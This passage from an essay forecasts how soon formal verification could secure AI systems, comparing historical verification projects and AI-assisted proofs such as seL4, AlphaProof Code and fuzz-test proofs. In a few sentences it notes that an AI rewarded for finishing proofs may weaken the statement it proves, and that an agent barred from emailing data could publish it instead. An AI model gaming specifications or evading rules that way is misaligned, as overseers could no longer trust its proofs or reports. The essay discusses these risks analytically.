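Four of the efforts with a usable starting date reached routine use, in roughly 2, 4, 6 and 9 years, a median of 5 years. This is far below seL4's 15 years, partly because Facebook bought a finished tool and AWS adopted one that already existed. The median is a reasonable starting estimate for an organisation that wants to apply a mature method to its own code and will accept a limited guarantee, but it is little help in estimating how long it would take to invent a new kind of proof.

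| Payoff level | Case | Clock starts | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A flaw found | Data-loss bug in DynamoDB's design | AWS takes up TLA+, 2011 | about 1 |
| 1. A flaw found | Known bug in a Windows floppy-disk driver | SLAM begins, early 2000 | about 1 |
| 2. A property proved | ML-KEM and SHA-3 in SymCrypt | Aeneas published, 2022 | about 4 |
| 3. A real system demonstrated | The same code in Windows Insider builds | Project announced, June 2025 | about 1 |
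| 4. Routine use in one organisation | Infer at Facebook | Monoidics bought, July 2013 | 2 at most |
| 4. Routine use in one organisation | TLA+ at AWS | AWS takes up TLA+, 2011 | 4 at most |
| 4. Routine use in one organisation | Formal verification of Intel's processors | Division bug, 1994 | about 6 |
| 4. Routine use in one organisation | SDV as a quality gate for Windows 7 | SLAM begins, early 2000 | 9 at most |
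| 4. Routine use in one organisation | Verified SymCrypt code in ordinary Windows releases | Project announced, June 2025 | more than 1 |
| 5. Standard practice across an industry | Formal methods in cloud software | AWS takes up TLA+, 2011 | more than 13 |

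## Which group of cases fits which AI safety tool

A new tool has no record of its own, so a forecaster has to match it to older cases by the features that made them fast or slow. Five questions cover most of those features:

1. Does a specification exist? Without one there is nothing to prove.
2. Does the theory exist? HACMS started with a verified kernel and compiler, while UCLA's secure Unix project had neither.
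3. Does one organisation own both the problem and the fix? Microsoft could repair its own drivers but not other companies'.
4. Is there a demonstration target? The HACMS researchers had particular vehicles to protect from professional attackers.
5. Who else must adopt the result? The corrections to the TLS 1.3 draft reached everybody through the standard, while ExpressOS needed users whose existing software didn't work on it.

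If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the academic class fits best, however much money is available. If both answers are yes, a tool with a single owner belongs with the in-house teams, and a tool with a funder and a demonstration target belongs with the crash programmes. A tool with none of these belongs in the academic class. The fifth question determines which endpoint to use, because a company can reach routine use alone but can't change a whole industry's habits.

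These questions would be expected to sort the cases well, since they were drawn from them. A Strange Attractor lists similar barriers to formal verification: missing tools, the cost of using them, and finished code that nobody adopts. Cost isn't among the five questions because AI is changing it so quickly.

### Systems without a specification

The first question rules out more systems than one might expect. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Mike Dodds explains why with two imagined alien invasions. In the first, the aliens will spare humanity if it delivers a formally verified version of the compiler GCC within a year. Dodds thinks humanity could do this for less than the $2.2–2.4 billion cost of a series of Marvel films, since the CompCert project has already shown how to verify a compiler. In the second, the aliens want a verified web browser, and humanity is doomed because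 nobody can say precisely what a web browser is.

Dodds concludes that verifying a system with a good specification is "not difficult, merely expensive". Good specifications tend to be mathematically simple and easy to reason about. They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything else, designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels naturally have such specifications and are also formal verification's success stories. Dodds calls them a "tiny and very unrepresentative niche". Most of the cases in all three reference classes come from that niche or close to it, so their lags are weak evidence about systems outside it.

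One reply from defenders of provable safety is that people could get better at writing specifications. *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), a newsletter sympathetic to the field, describes Dodds's objection as a problem of elicitation and validation, meaning finding out what people want and checking that the specification captures it, and argues that somebody should fund an organisation to work on this. Such work might help where people have clear wishes that nobody has written down, but not where Dodds is right that no coherent specification is possible.

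The stronger reply is that a specification can leave out most of a system. Dodds gives the example of the programming language Rust, whose compiler guarantees that a program in the language's safe subset has no memory errors, whatever else the program does. Engineers could prove that a browser has no memory errors without defining what a browser is. Similarly, a proof about the software that contains an AI model doesn't need a definition of good behaviour for the model.

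### Verified software around a model

An AI model runs inside a lot of ordinary software. A sandbox limits what the model can reach, inference code passes users' queries to the model and returns its answers, and a storage system holds the weights (the numbers the model learned in training).

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project to build inference software with machine-checked guarantees. Safeguarded AI's 2026 cybersecurity call funds the project, which involves researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland. Inference software often runs several customers' queries on the same chip. If the isolation between them fails, one customer could see another's data. A different kind of flaw could let an attacker shut down a service that businesses and governments depend on.

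Part of the specification resembles seL4's: one customer's software must not read or change another's data. Protecting the weights takes more thought. A natural specification would be that nothing leaving the computer depends on the weights, but every answer the model gives depends on them. A weaker rule could limit how much data leaves. If the weights fill a terabyte and a verified component lets out at most 10 kilobytes a second, copying them all would take more than three years. (An attacker who compressed the weights would need less time.)

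In June 2026, RAND, an American research institute, published an expert survey on whether formal methods could, as Society Speaks (2026) puts it, "meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs". Two months later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed facilities to protect models from the most capable state attackers. These facilities would separate the system into strict partitions, use hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and verify the protocols for communication between partitions.

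RAND says that "proven technologies" are enough to build such a centre today. But it recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes, so its claim is not evidence that a working centre has been demonstrated. The centres would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, which suits emergency services or national security better than a public chatbot that changes every few weeks.

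An AI company that verifies its own sandbox resembles AWS or Microsoft in the in-house class, because it owns the code and is harmed if an agent escapes or a thief takes the weights. The resemblance is weaker for chip firmware and drivers, which usually belong to another company. Keystone fits the crash-programme class better because its funder wants production-grade components on a schedule.

A company's proof may also have to satisfy outsiders. In May 2026, the *AViD Workshop 2026* brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how third parties could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them, with formal verification as one option. If the proof is meant for a regulator, the regulator has to accept the specification too, which adds a delay that AWS didn't face when it checked its own designs.

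None of this proves that the model makes good decisions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that verification can't remove every risk, but argues that securing the parts of a system that people can define formally would still substantially reduce an AI agent's opportunities to exploit it.

### Checking answers and actions against rules

A second kind of tool checks what an AI system says or tries to do. AWS's automated reasoning checks, which it previewed in December 2024 and released generally in August 2025, are a commercial example. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to answer questions about parental leave. The check works in four steps:

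1. A language model turns the company's policy document into formal rules, and someone at the company reviews them.
2. When an employee asks a question, a language model translates the question and the chatbot's answer into the same formal language.
3. An automatic solver compares the answer with the rules.
4. The service reports whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or leaves something open.

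One rule might be:

eligible → full_time and months_employed ≥ 12

If the chatbot tells a full-time employee of eight months that they are eligible, the solver can quickly and reliably find the contradiction, because 8 is less than 12. The two translations are the weak points. If the policy requires 12 months of continuous service and the first translation drops "continuous", the solver will approve some wrong answers even though it works correctly.

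AWS advertises accuracy of up to 99%, which is a measured success rate, not a proof that covers every possible answer. At 99%, a service that checked a million answers a day would still get about 10,000 wrong, though that may be a big improvement for a company that had no check before.

An AI agent's actions can be easier to check than its answers. When an agent asks to delete a file, its request names the file and the operation, so no language model has to translate the request before it can be checked. Developers can then use a policy language such as Cedar to specify which requests are allowed. *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Byron Cook of AWS and Kathleen Fisher, covers policy checks and future guardrails for agents.

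A rule about requests covers only the effects its author thought of. An agent forbidden to email customer data could publish it on a web page instead. The American standards agency NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrail rules can withstand every attack. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of formal systems, and NIST concludes that operators should keep monitoring their AI systems and updating the rules. The result limits what rule-checking can cover, but not how soon it can be useful. For example, a bank can still benefit from a proof that an agent never transfers more than a set amount.

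Rule-checking fits with the in-house team cases because the solvers already exist, and a company can write its own rules and install the checker without waiting for anyone else. AWS's access-policy tool, Zelkova, is a particularly close precedent.

### Proved bounds on neural networks

Proving something about the model itself is much harder. Consider a tiny network that computes the absolute value of a number x between −1 and 1:

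a = max(0, x)  
b = max(0, −x)  
output = a + b

Suppose the specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5. A quick method finds a range for each step. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the method can only show that the output is at most 2. The specification is true, but this method can't prove it because it doesn't account for a and b never both being positive. Splitting the problem by the sign of x solves this. When x is positive, b is 0, and when x is negative, a is 0, so the output is at most 1 in both cases.

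Each such split can double the number of cases. A network with 1,000 units that could each go either way might need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰¹. Verification tools avoid most splits by calculating tighter ranges, but the problem still grows quickly with the size of the network and the set of inputs.

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared these tools since 2020. Its benchmarks in recent years have ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 parameters to VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million. A typical task is to check whether a network would still give an image the same label if the pixels changed slightly. Even if it would, the label may be wrong. The number of parameters is an imperfect guide to difficulty, since the check is much easier when only one pixel may change than when all of them may change.

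Small networks that control machines are the most promising case. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cites a study of an emergency braking system with a learned controller. The verification tool calculated every state the system could reach from a range of starting conditions, then checked whether any were unsafe. This case has a specification, a theory and an obvious demonstration, so a crash programme could be a fair comparison. The proof still depends on the accuracy of the model of the car's braking, which was the weak point of the HACMS ground vehicle.

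Language models have billions of parameters or more, so researchers have had to start with very small networks. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest number from a short list, then proved lower bounds on how often the networks were right. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible lists, so a computer can try them all. The researchers looked for shorter proofs that relied on understanding how the network worked inside. These proofs tended to give weaker bounds, but a more accurate understanding gave tighter ones.

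Testing every possible input is infeasible for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Someone would need to understand the model well enough to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one, and no existing theory provides that understanding.

*Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the abstract of a keynote at the PLDI conference, rejects the view that formal methods can't scale to large models. The speaker presents methods that certify properties such as a low risk of catastrophic conversations, with guarantees that generalise better than those from ordinary tests. A bound on how often a model fails over a defined range of conversations would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that the model never fails, and an attacker could look for conversations outside the range. Stronger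 proofs about frontier models belong in the group of academic cases that still needed new theory.

### Guarantees about the physical world

The most ambitious tool would prove that an AI system's actions don't harm people. It does badly on every question. Nobody has a general specification of harm or an adequate mathematical model of society. No organisation is responsible for the whole problem, and a guarantee for one AI developer wouldn't restrain the others. Demonstrations are possible in narrow areas such as power grids. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* still lists critical physical infrastructure among its goals, but the programme cancelled the phase that would have turned such work into products.

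Even for narrower systems, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that machine learning in physical systems needs a new engineering discipline. The research gaps it identifies include new learning algorithms and the theory to go with them.

There may be no good reference class for this tool. The academic cases look closest because they include long waits for new theory, but most of them concerned software with a clear specification. It took roughly 30 years to get from the first serious attempts to verify an operating system to seL4, which gives some idea of the possible delay. But this is one case, chosen because somebody eventually succeeded, and seL4's developers didn't have to define harm.

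A forecaster can treat the academic lag as a minimum and assign a substantial probability to the guarantee never arriving. If that probability is above 50%, the forecast has no median date.

| Tool | Specification? | Theory? | One owner? | Demonstration target? | Who else must adopt it? | Closest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software around a model | Yes, for isolation | Yes | Mostly | Yes, withstanding attackers | Few others at first | In-house team, or crash programme if an outsider builds it |
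| Rule-checking of answers and actions | Yes, where people can write the rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few others | In-house team |
| Bounds on small networks | Yes, for narrow properties | Yes | Often | Yes, such as a braking controller | Sometimes a regulator | Crash programme |
| Strong proofs about frontier models | Only for narrow properties | No | Yes | Not yet | Other AI developers | Academic formal methods |
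| Effects in the physical world | Only in narrow areas | Mostly no | No | Only in narrow areas | Most developers and many governments | Possibly none |

### Objections from Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as part of a portfolio but argues that many papers overstate what it can do for AI safety.

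One complaint is that model weights are far too complex to reason about. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion parameters is much too large for the tools to verify usefully. Some proofs also treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact, so their conclusions may not hold for the program that runs. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree about the weights, so they want AI to turn what neural networks learn into ordinary code with a proof attached.

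Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code could compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it can't, companies will keep using neural networks for those tasks, and somebody will still have to deal with the risks. This seems right on present evidence, since nobody has turned a large language model's general abilities into verifiable code.

Hatfield-Dodds also thinks it would be hard to keep AI as a mere tool. A user can turn the tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks it for the best next action, carries that action out automatically and asks again. This is a stronger objection to plans that rely on AI staying passive than to containment, because seL4's isolation holds whether the program in a partition is a camera driver or an agent.

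Omohundro defends this broader approach in online comments. Engineers would model systems formally and design them so that a specified class of adversaries provably could not break specified safety rules, such as a rule against leaking cryptographic keys. Omohundro wants this protection for software, hardware, cryptography and "social mechanisms". The first three have a long record of formal work, but it is much less clear what a proof against the manipulation of people would look like.

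Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the world model in guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that time working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model at least makes everyone's assumptions explicit. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't make the model any quicker to build or check.

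Hatfield-Dodds is most exasperated by the example of a DNA synthesiser that must prove its products are safe for humans. Biologists don't know what all human DNA does, and Hatfield-Dodds compares the demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A machine with a narrower requirement could refuse any order that contains a long enough match to a sequence on a list of known pathogens. Engineers could specify and verify that check today, though it wouldn't stop dangerous sequences missing from the list.

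Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provably safe infrastructure could block an attack at several stages, not only at the synthesiser. In their scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Having several checks makes a gap in any one of them less serious, but laboratories and drone makers would all have to adopt the technology, and adoption was the slowest part of the academic record.

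Dickson raises a more general doubt in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof that a drone can't crash or hurt anyone would be worth a great deal of money even without AI risk. Dickson argues that if such proofs were remotely practical, real examples would come readily to mind. Omohundro attributes their absence to cost. People can already write proofs of safety properties, but the work is so laborious that they usually attempt it only when the stakes are high. Omohundro expects AI to make it fast and cheap soon.

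If cost is the main obstacle, cheaper proofs should quickly produce many new examples. That has started to happen for software, where Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 libraries, but those are properties of code. If proofs about what drones do to people remain rare while software proofs multiply, Dickson's objection will look stronger for the physical world and weaker for everything else.

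The newsletter that took up Dodds's objection makes a similar distinction. In late 2025 it dropped the name "Progress in GSAI", short for guaranteed safe AI, and turned to AI security, partly because the older idea seemed "very scifi". In an early 2026 edition, the writer still says they rooted for Safeguarded AI all along, and expects the programme to pursue security applications aggressively under Ammann.

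### Whether the classes are stages of one process

The three classes may be successive stages rather than alternatives, with academics inventing a method, a crash programme showing that it works, and companies adopting it. If so, choosing the in-house class for a new idea assumes that the first two stages are already finished.

seL4 fits this description well:

| Period | What happened | Years |
|---|---|---|
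| 2004–2009 | Researchers designed and verified the kernel | 5 |
| 2009–2012 | No crash programme had yet taken it up | 3 |
| 2012–2015 | HACMS put it on a flying helicopter | 3 |
| 2015–2021 | NIO had not yet started its operating system | 6 |
| 2021–2024 | NIO built the system and put it into production | 3 |

A forecaster who looked only at NIO would see a lag of 3 years, although the whole process took about 20. Nine of those years passed between the stages. During the gaps, the researchers proved further properties and other organisations put seL4 into products. Still, the gaps show that one stage doesn't automatically start when the previous one ends. A funder may be able to shorten a gap more easily than the research itself.

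In other cases, the stages were less orderly. Project Everest did research and deployment at the same time, and its researchers' fixes to the TLS 1.3 draft went straight into the standard. Microsoft developed SLAM in-house. So the stages can overlap, and a project can skip some of them and be useful early. But both projects built on earlier work, since SLAM relied on model checking and Everest on an existing proof language.

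The pattern has continued with AI. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how a fleet of AI agents helped build a verified system from applications down to hardware. It uses CompCert, seL4 and other expert-built systems as its baseline, and presents the result as completing a mission from 1992 that had been on hold for its last fifteen years until AI became capable enough.

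Anyone who uses a fast class should be able to name the finished work that the new project will start from. For a sandbox this could be seL4, and for rule-checking it could be the solvers behind Zelkova. A proof that an AI system won't harm people has no comparable starting point, so the lags have to be added together. If the theory would take 10 years and a demonstration another 3, the forecast is 13 years. Averaging the two classes would give 6.5 years, when the theory wouldn't be ready yet.

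### How arguments about reference classes go wrong

Suppose an advocate says that HACMS put verified software on a helicopter in three years, so provable AI safety could arrive by 2029. A sceptic answers that people have been verifying software for more than 55 years and it still isn't mainstream. Both are right about the history, but the advocate is generalizing from isolating a camera program to making AI safe, while the sceptic has changed the milestone from a demonstration to full adoption. They might well agree that an AI company could have a verified sandbox within five years, and their main disagreement may be about how much it would help.

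People tend to prefer the class that supports what they already believe, and with so many cases to choose from they can usually find one. A few checks make this easier to notice:

- Answer the five questions in writing before looking up any lags. It is even better to ask someone who doesn't know which class is fastest.
- State the tool, the starting event and the payoff level, and see whether any of them changes during the argument.
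- Look for failures in the class. If there are none, somebody has probably left them out.
- Ask each side to accept an awkward case. Someone who cites HACMS should also count ARIA's cancelled work on physical systems, and someone who cites miTLS should also count HACL* in Firefox.

Changing the reference class can be reasonable when the plan has changed. Dalrymple's precedents went from the Large Hadron Collider to HACMS in about two years, but the plan had also changed, from modeling much of the world to building a verified firewall. A firewall is more like the helicopter mission computer in HACMS than a particle accelerator. If the plan had stayed the same, the new precedents would have been a reason to suspect bias.

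## How much AI-written proofs shorten the historical delays

Most of the lags in the three reference classes come from a time when people wrote the difficult proofs by hand. AI systems now write long proofs with little help, so a forecaster who has chosen a class still has to shorten its lags. The reduction is smaller than the speedup in proof writing, because writing proofs took only part of the time.

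### Dividing a lag into parts

If the theory behind a tool already exists, its lag has three parts. People work out the specification, somebody proves that the system meets it, and an organisation puts the result to use. Suppose these take S, P and A years, and AI makes them a, b and c times faster. The corrected lag is then:

S/a + P/b + A/c

An organisation that expects the in-house median of 5 years might spend 1 year on specification, 2.5 years on proof and 1.5 years on adoption. If AI made proving 100 times faster and changed nothing else, the proof would take nine days, but the total lag would still be about 2.5 years. Speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

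| What AI speeds up | Specification | Proof | Adoption | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Proof, 10 times | 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| Proof, 100 times | 1 | 0.025 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Proof, 100 times; specification, 2 times | 0.5 | 0.025 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Proof, 100 times; specification and adoption, 2 times | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.75 | 1.3 |

In this example, speeding up proving 100 times instead of 10 would save less than three additional months. Doubling the speed of adoption would save nine months.

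The split in the example is invented, but several real projects have a date for their first proof, which limits how much time faster proofs could have saved:

| Case | Years up to the proof | Years from the proof to routine use |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, in defence forces | 5 | 10 |
| CompCert, in safety-critical projects | about 4 | 9 at most |
| HACL*, in Firefox | about 1 | 2 at most |

Even if the seL4 team had finished its proof on the first day, the kernel would have taken ten years to reach routine use, assuming the same delays afterwards. A restrictive licence was in force for about half of that time. The average technology in Redwine and Riddle's study likewise spent 7.5 of its 17 years spreading after it was usable.

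The formula treats the three speed-ups as independent, which isn't quite right. A failed proof often exposes a mistake in the specification, so a team that learns of the failure within an hour will finish the specification sooner. Faster proof-writing also makes it easier to update a proof when the code changes, which removes one obstacle to adoption. The formula also leaves out the time needed to invent new theory. For strong proofs about frontier models, that could take longer than the other three parts together.

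### The quadratic cost estimate

One of the few attempts to put numbers on all this comes from A Strange Attractor. The article combines three findings, partly from seL4. Proof effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof, the length of the proof grows with the square of the length of the specification, and the specification grows in proportion to the code. Doubling the code therefore quadruples the effort. With seL4 as the base, at 20 person-years for 10,000 lines, a program of n lines needs:

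20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years

If the effort of verifying a program grows with the square of its length, a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years, or 200 if AI made the work ten times faster. Forty people would still need five years, even if they could divide the work perfectly. Linux has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many as seL4, so it would need 16 million times the effort. Even if experts could now verify seL4 in 8 person-years, Linux would take 128 million person-years.

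The formula also means that, with a 100-fold speed-up, the same effort can verify a program only ten times as long. The article assumes a maximum effort of 7,500 person-years, an estimate of the work that had gone into Linux by 2008. It estimates that this would be enough to verify about 100,000 lines without AI, 500,000 with a tenfold speed-up and 1 million with a 100-fold speed-up.

The article based its guess at the speed-up on two other fields. AI was solving competition mathematics roughly 100 times faster than the time limits for humans, but studies of programmers using AI found anything from a 56% speed-up to a 19% slowdown. The article estimated a speed-up of 3 to 10 times over the next few years unless somebody made a major effort, and called even that "far from guaranteed".

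The quadratic rule is the weakest part of the estimate. By the article's own account, its effort figures come from a single project and exclude writing the specification. A kernel is also an unusually bad case, because almost any part can affect the others. Ten independent libraries of 10,000 lines each would take 200 person-years by the same formula, a tenth of the effort for one program of 100,000 lines. Developers who can divide a system into parts with clear boundaries avoid most of the growth in effort.

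### Speed-ups on individual proofs

When Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code was new, a researcher at Galois was surprised by how well it could write proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the agent completed many complex steps independently but needed an expert to act as its "project manager".

A later experiment measured the time saved on a whole project. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that might use the same data in conflicting ways. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, reports that the work took 27 working days with AI and produced 39,000 lines. The estimate without AI was five to six months. At 21 working days a month, that is a speed-up of four to five times, well within A Strange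 Attractor's range.

Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, while Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies. The reasoning about function calls alone took two days. Nobody repeated the project without AI, so the comparison depends on a guess about how long that would have taken. But the comparison includes the time Sergey spent thinking, so it is more useful for forecasting than the speed of the AI alone.

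Much larger speed-ups are possible when the human work is already finished. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. In 2024, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard started a community effort to write a proof that Lean could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude produced the first complete one in 11 days, working largely on its own. By then, the community effort had been running for at least 50 times as long. Claude's proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

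This is close to a pure test of proving speed. Fermat stated the theorem around 1637, Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and nobody has to change their software to benefit. Claude didn't have to negotiate a specification or persuade a customer, so its 11 days are evidence about b in the formula but not about a or c.

Software can give a similar result if the specification is short. *Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, passed the library's test suite and proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. The theorem covers every compression level and any data smaller than a gigabyte.

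A Strange Attractor had suggested zlib as a target and counted 55,000 lines, which would take about 600 person-years by its formula. That estimate isn't fairly comparable to the AI's work, which proved one property of a rewritten library. A pair of functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem without compressing anything.

### Proofs that 239 programs do not crash

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem applied AI provers to existing software on a much larger scale. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, or running them on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether they crash. Each library has one or more small test programs for this, and Anthropic and Theorem wanted to replace the tests with proofs.

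EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 test programs from 123 libraries exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes. This means they exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check programmers put in code to catch impossible situations). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

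Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. It patched some of them, so part of the guarantee applies to corrected code that the libraries' users won't have until the maintainers accept the patches. Claude couldn't finish proofs for some other programs, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications. The 239 include only the successes, so dividing the few weeks by 239 would leave out the failures, much like the survivorship bias in the older cases.

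The project was fast partly because it needed very little new specification. The fuzz tests already existed, so somebody had decided which functions to run and what counted as a failure. Anthropic and Theorem could then state one general property and apply it to every program, much as Microsoft applied each of its driver rules to thousands of drivers. They made S small by choosing a property that hardly varies between libraries.

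That property is much weaker than seL4's full correctness, since a program that never crashes can still give the wrong answer. For example, a decompression function that always returned an empty file would satisfy it, as would an online shop that showed customers each other's orders. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs, meaning violations of the unwritten rules for how software should behave. They rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for.

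The ratio of 20 person-years for one kernel to a few weeks for 123 libraries therefore doesn't measure a speed-up. The weaker property is still valuable, since A Strange Attractor attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors.

The guarantee is also limited to single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, and it assumes a simplified model of Linux. The programs run on RISC-V processors, whereas most PCs and servers use x86 and most phones use Arm.

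The restriction to one kind of processor already looks temporary. On 30 October 2026, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete x86 program running as a Linux process. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V. The team used frontier AI models with guidance from experts.

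The restriction to one thread may last longer. When several threads run at once, each can change data that another is using, and the number of possible orders of events grows very quickly. The multicore version of seL4 has lacked a proof since at least 2019. A Strange Attractor says it is unclear how much AI will help with the conceptual problems here.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal Shot

A closer match for seL4's proof arrived on 10 November 2026. Google DeepMind had used a system called AlphaProof Code to prove security properties of libsignal, the main implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe how it works:

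1. An AI agent, guided by people, writes the specification in Lean.
2. A formal description of Arm's 64-bit instructions states what each machine instruction does.
3. A team of AI agents searches for proofs without human help.
4. The system accepts a proof only if Lean confirms that it proves the approved specification.

The last step prevents the agents from making their job easier by changing the specification.

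The agents proved security properties that Signal is meant to guarantee. One is forward secrecy, which means a thief who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means a conversation becomes secret again some time after such a theft. The agents also proved properties of authentication and of the handshake, in which two phones agree on their first keys. These are the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol implementation.

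The proof has about 6.5 million lines, although the description of the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower count of over three million. It rests on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor description that people have to trust. Lean checks the rest, so there are about 250 lines of proof for every line that needs human judgement. A reviewer who read 200 lines an hour could read the trusted part in about 130 hours, although understanding it would probably take longer.

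Schock (2026), in a German news article also titled *AlphaProof Code*, reports that the process took four weeks and that Signal's staff gave feedback on the method. DeepMind also reintroduced two previously fixed bugs into a separate copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the copy was insecure. This was a useful test of the specification, because one that was too weak might have allowed the bugs.

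EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proof covers a small program built around libsignal for one-to-one sessions and messages, rather than the whole library. The proof therefore doesn't show that Signal as a whole is secure, and spyware on a phone could still read every message on the screen.

A public project called Signal Shot is working on the same protocol. De Moura presented its plan on 1 April 2026, shortly before the launch. The team would use Aeneas, the tool from Microsoft's SymCrypt project, to translate Signal's Rust code into Lean and then use AI to prove it correct. De Moura thought AI was already capable enough and that the remaining barrier was the platform's readiness.

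The two projects share a target and a proof assistant, but Signal Shot's plan starts from the code programmers write, while AlphaProof Code starts from the machine code. Signal Shot's proofs would therefore depend on the translation into Lean and on the Rust compiler. Starting from machine code removes the compiler from the trusted base but adds a description of the processor. Proofs about machine code may also need more frequent repair, because a new version of the compiler can change the machine code even if the Rust code stays the same.

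It makes most sense to count Signal Shot and AlphaProof Code as separate cases. Swarat Chaudhuri and Pushmeet Kohli, who worked on AlphaProof Code, sit with de Moura on the steering committee of CSLib, a library of computer science for Lean. But everyone credited with AlphaProof Code works at Google or Google DeepMind, and its method isn't the one Signal Shot planned. The seven months between de Moura's talk and DeepMind's announcement are not a lag for either project. Signal Shot's proof is a censored case, and the four weeks for AlphaProof Code probably leave out much of the time spent building the system.

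### Specification as the new bottleneck

Mistakes in the specification matter more when proofs are easy to produce. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. They have an interest in this conclusion because they work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but much of their evidence comes from other researchers' benchmarks.

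One danger is that the formal model doesn't match the program. Researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent on several computers. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored near 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the code.

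The theorem can also differ from what people meant. Another team gave an AI this deliberately false statement to translate into Lean:

if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51

The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ = 5 and adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. But the AI specified that x was a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Any statement can be proved from an impossible assumption, so a proof checker would have accepted a proof of the false statement. A safety specification could fail in the same way if it assumed, say, that an attacker never sends a message longer than the system allows.

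Such errors are common. In one study, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications. An AI rewarded for finishing proofs also has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving.

People can also introduce weaker statements. The cryptography company Succinct used Claude to verify the mathematics in its own paper on a system called VEIL. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a mistake in the trusted base had weakened a theorem, but that Claude proved the stronger version anyway. The team never caught Claude cheating, and it found most of the problems only after building a tool that made the trusted parts easier to review. The whole verification exposed a real bug and took one to two times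 as long as writing the paper.

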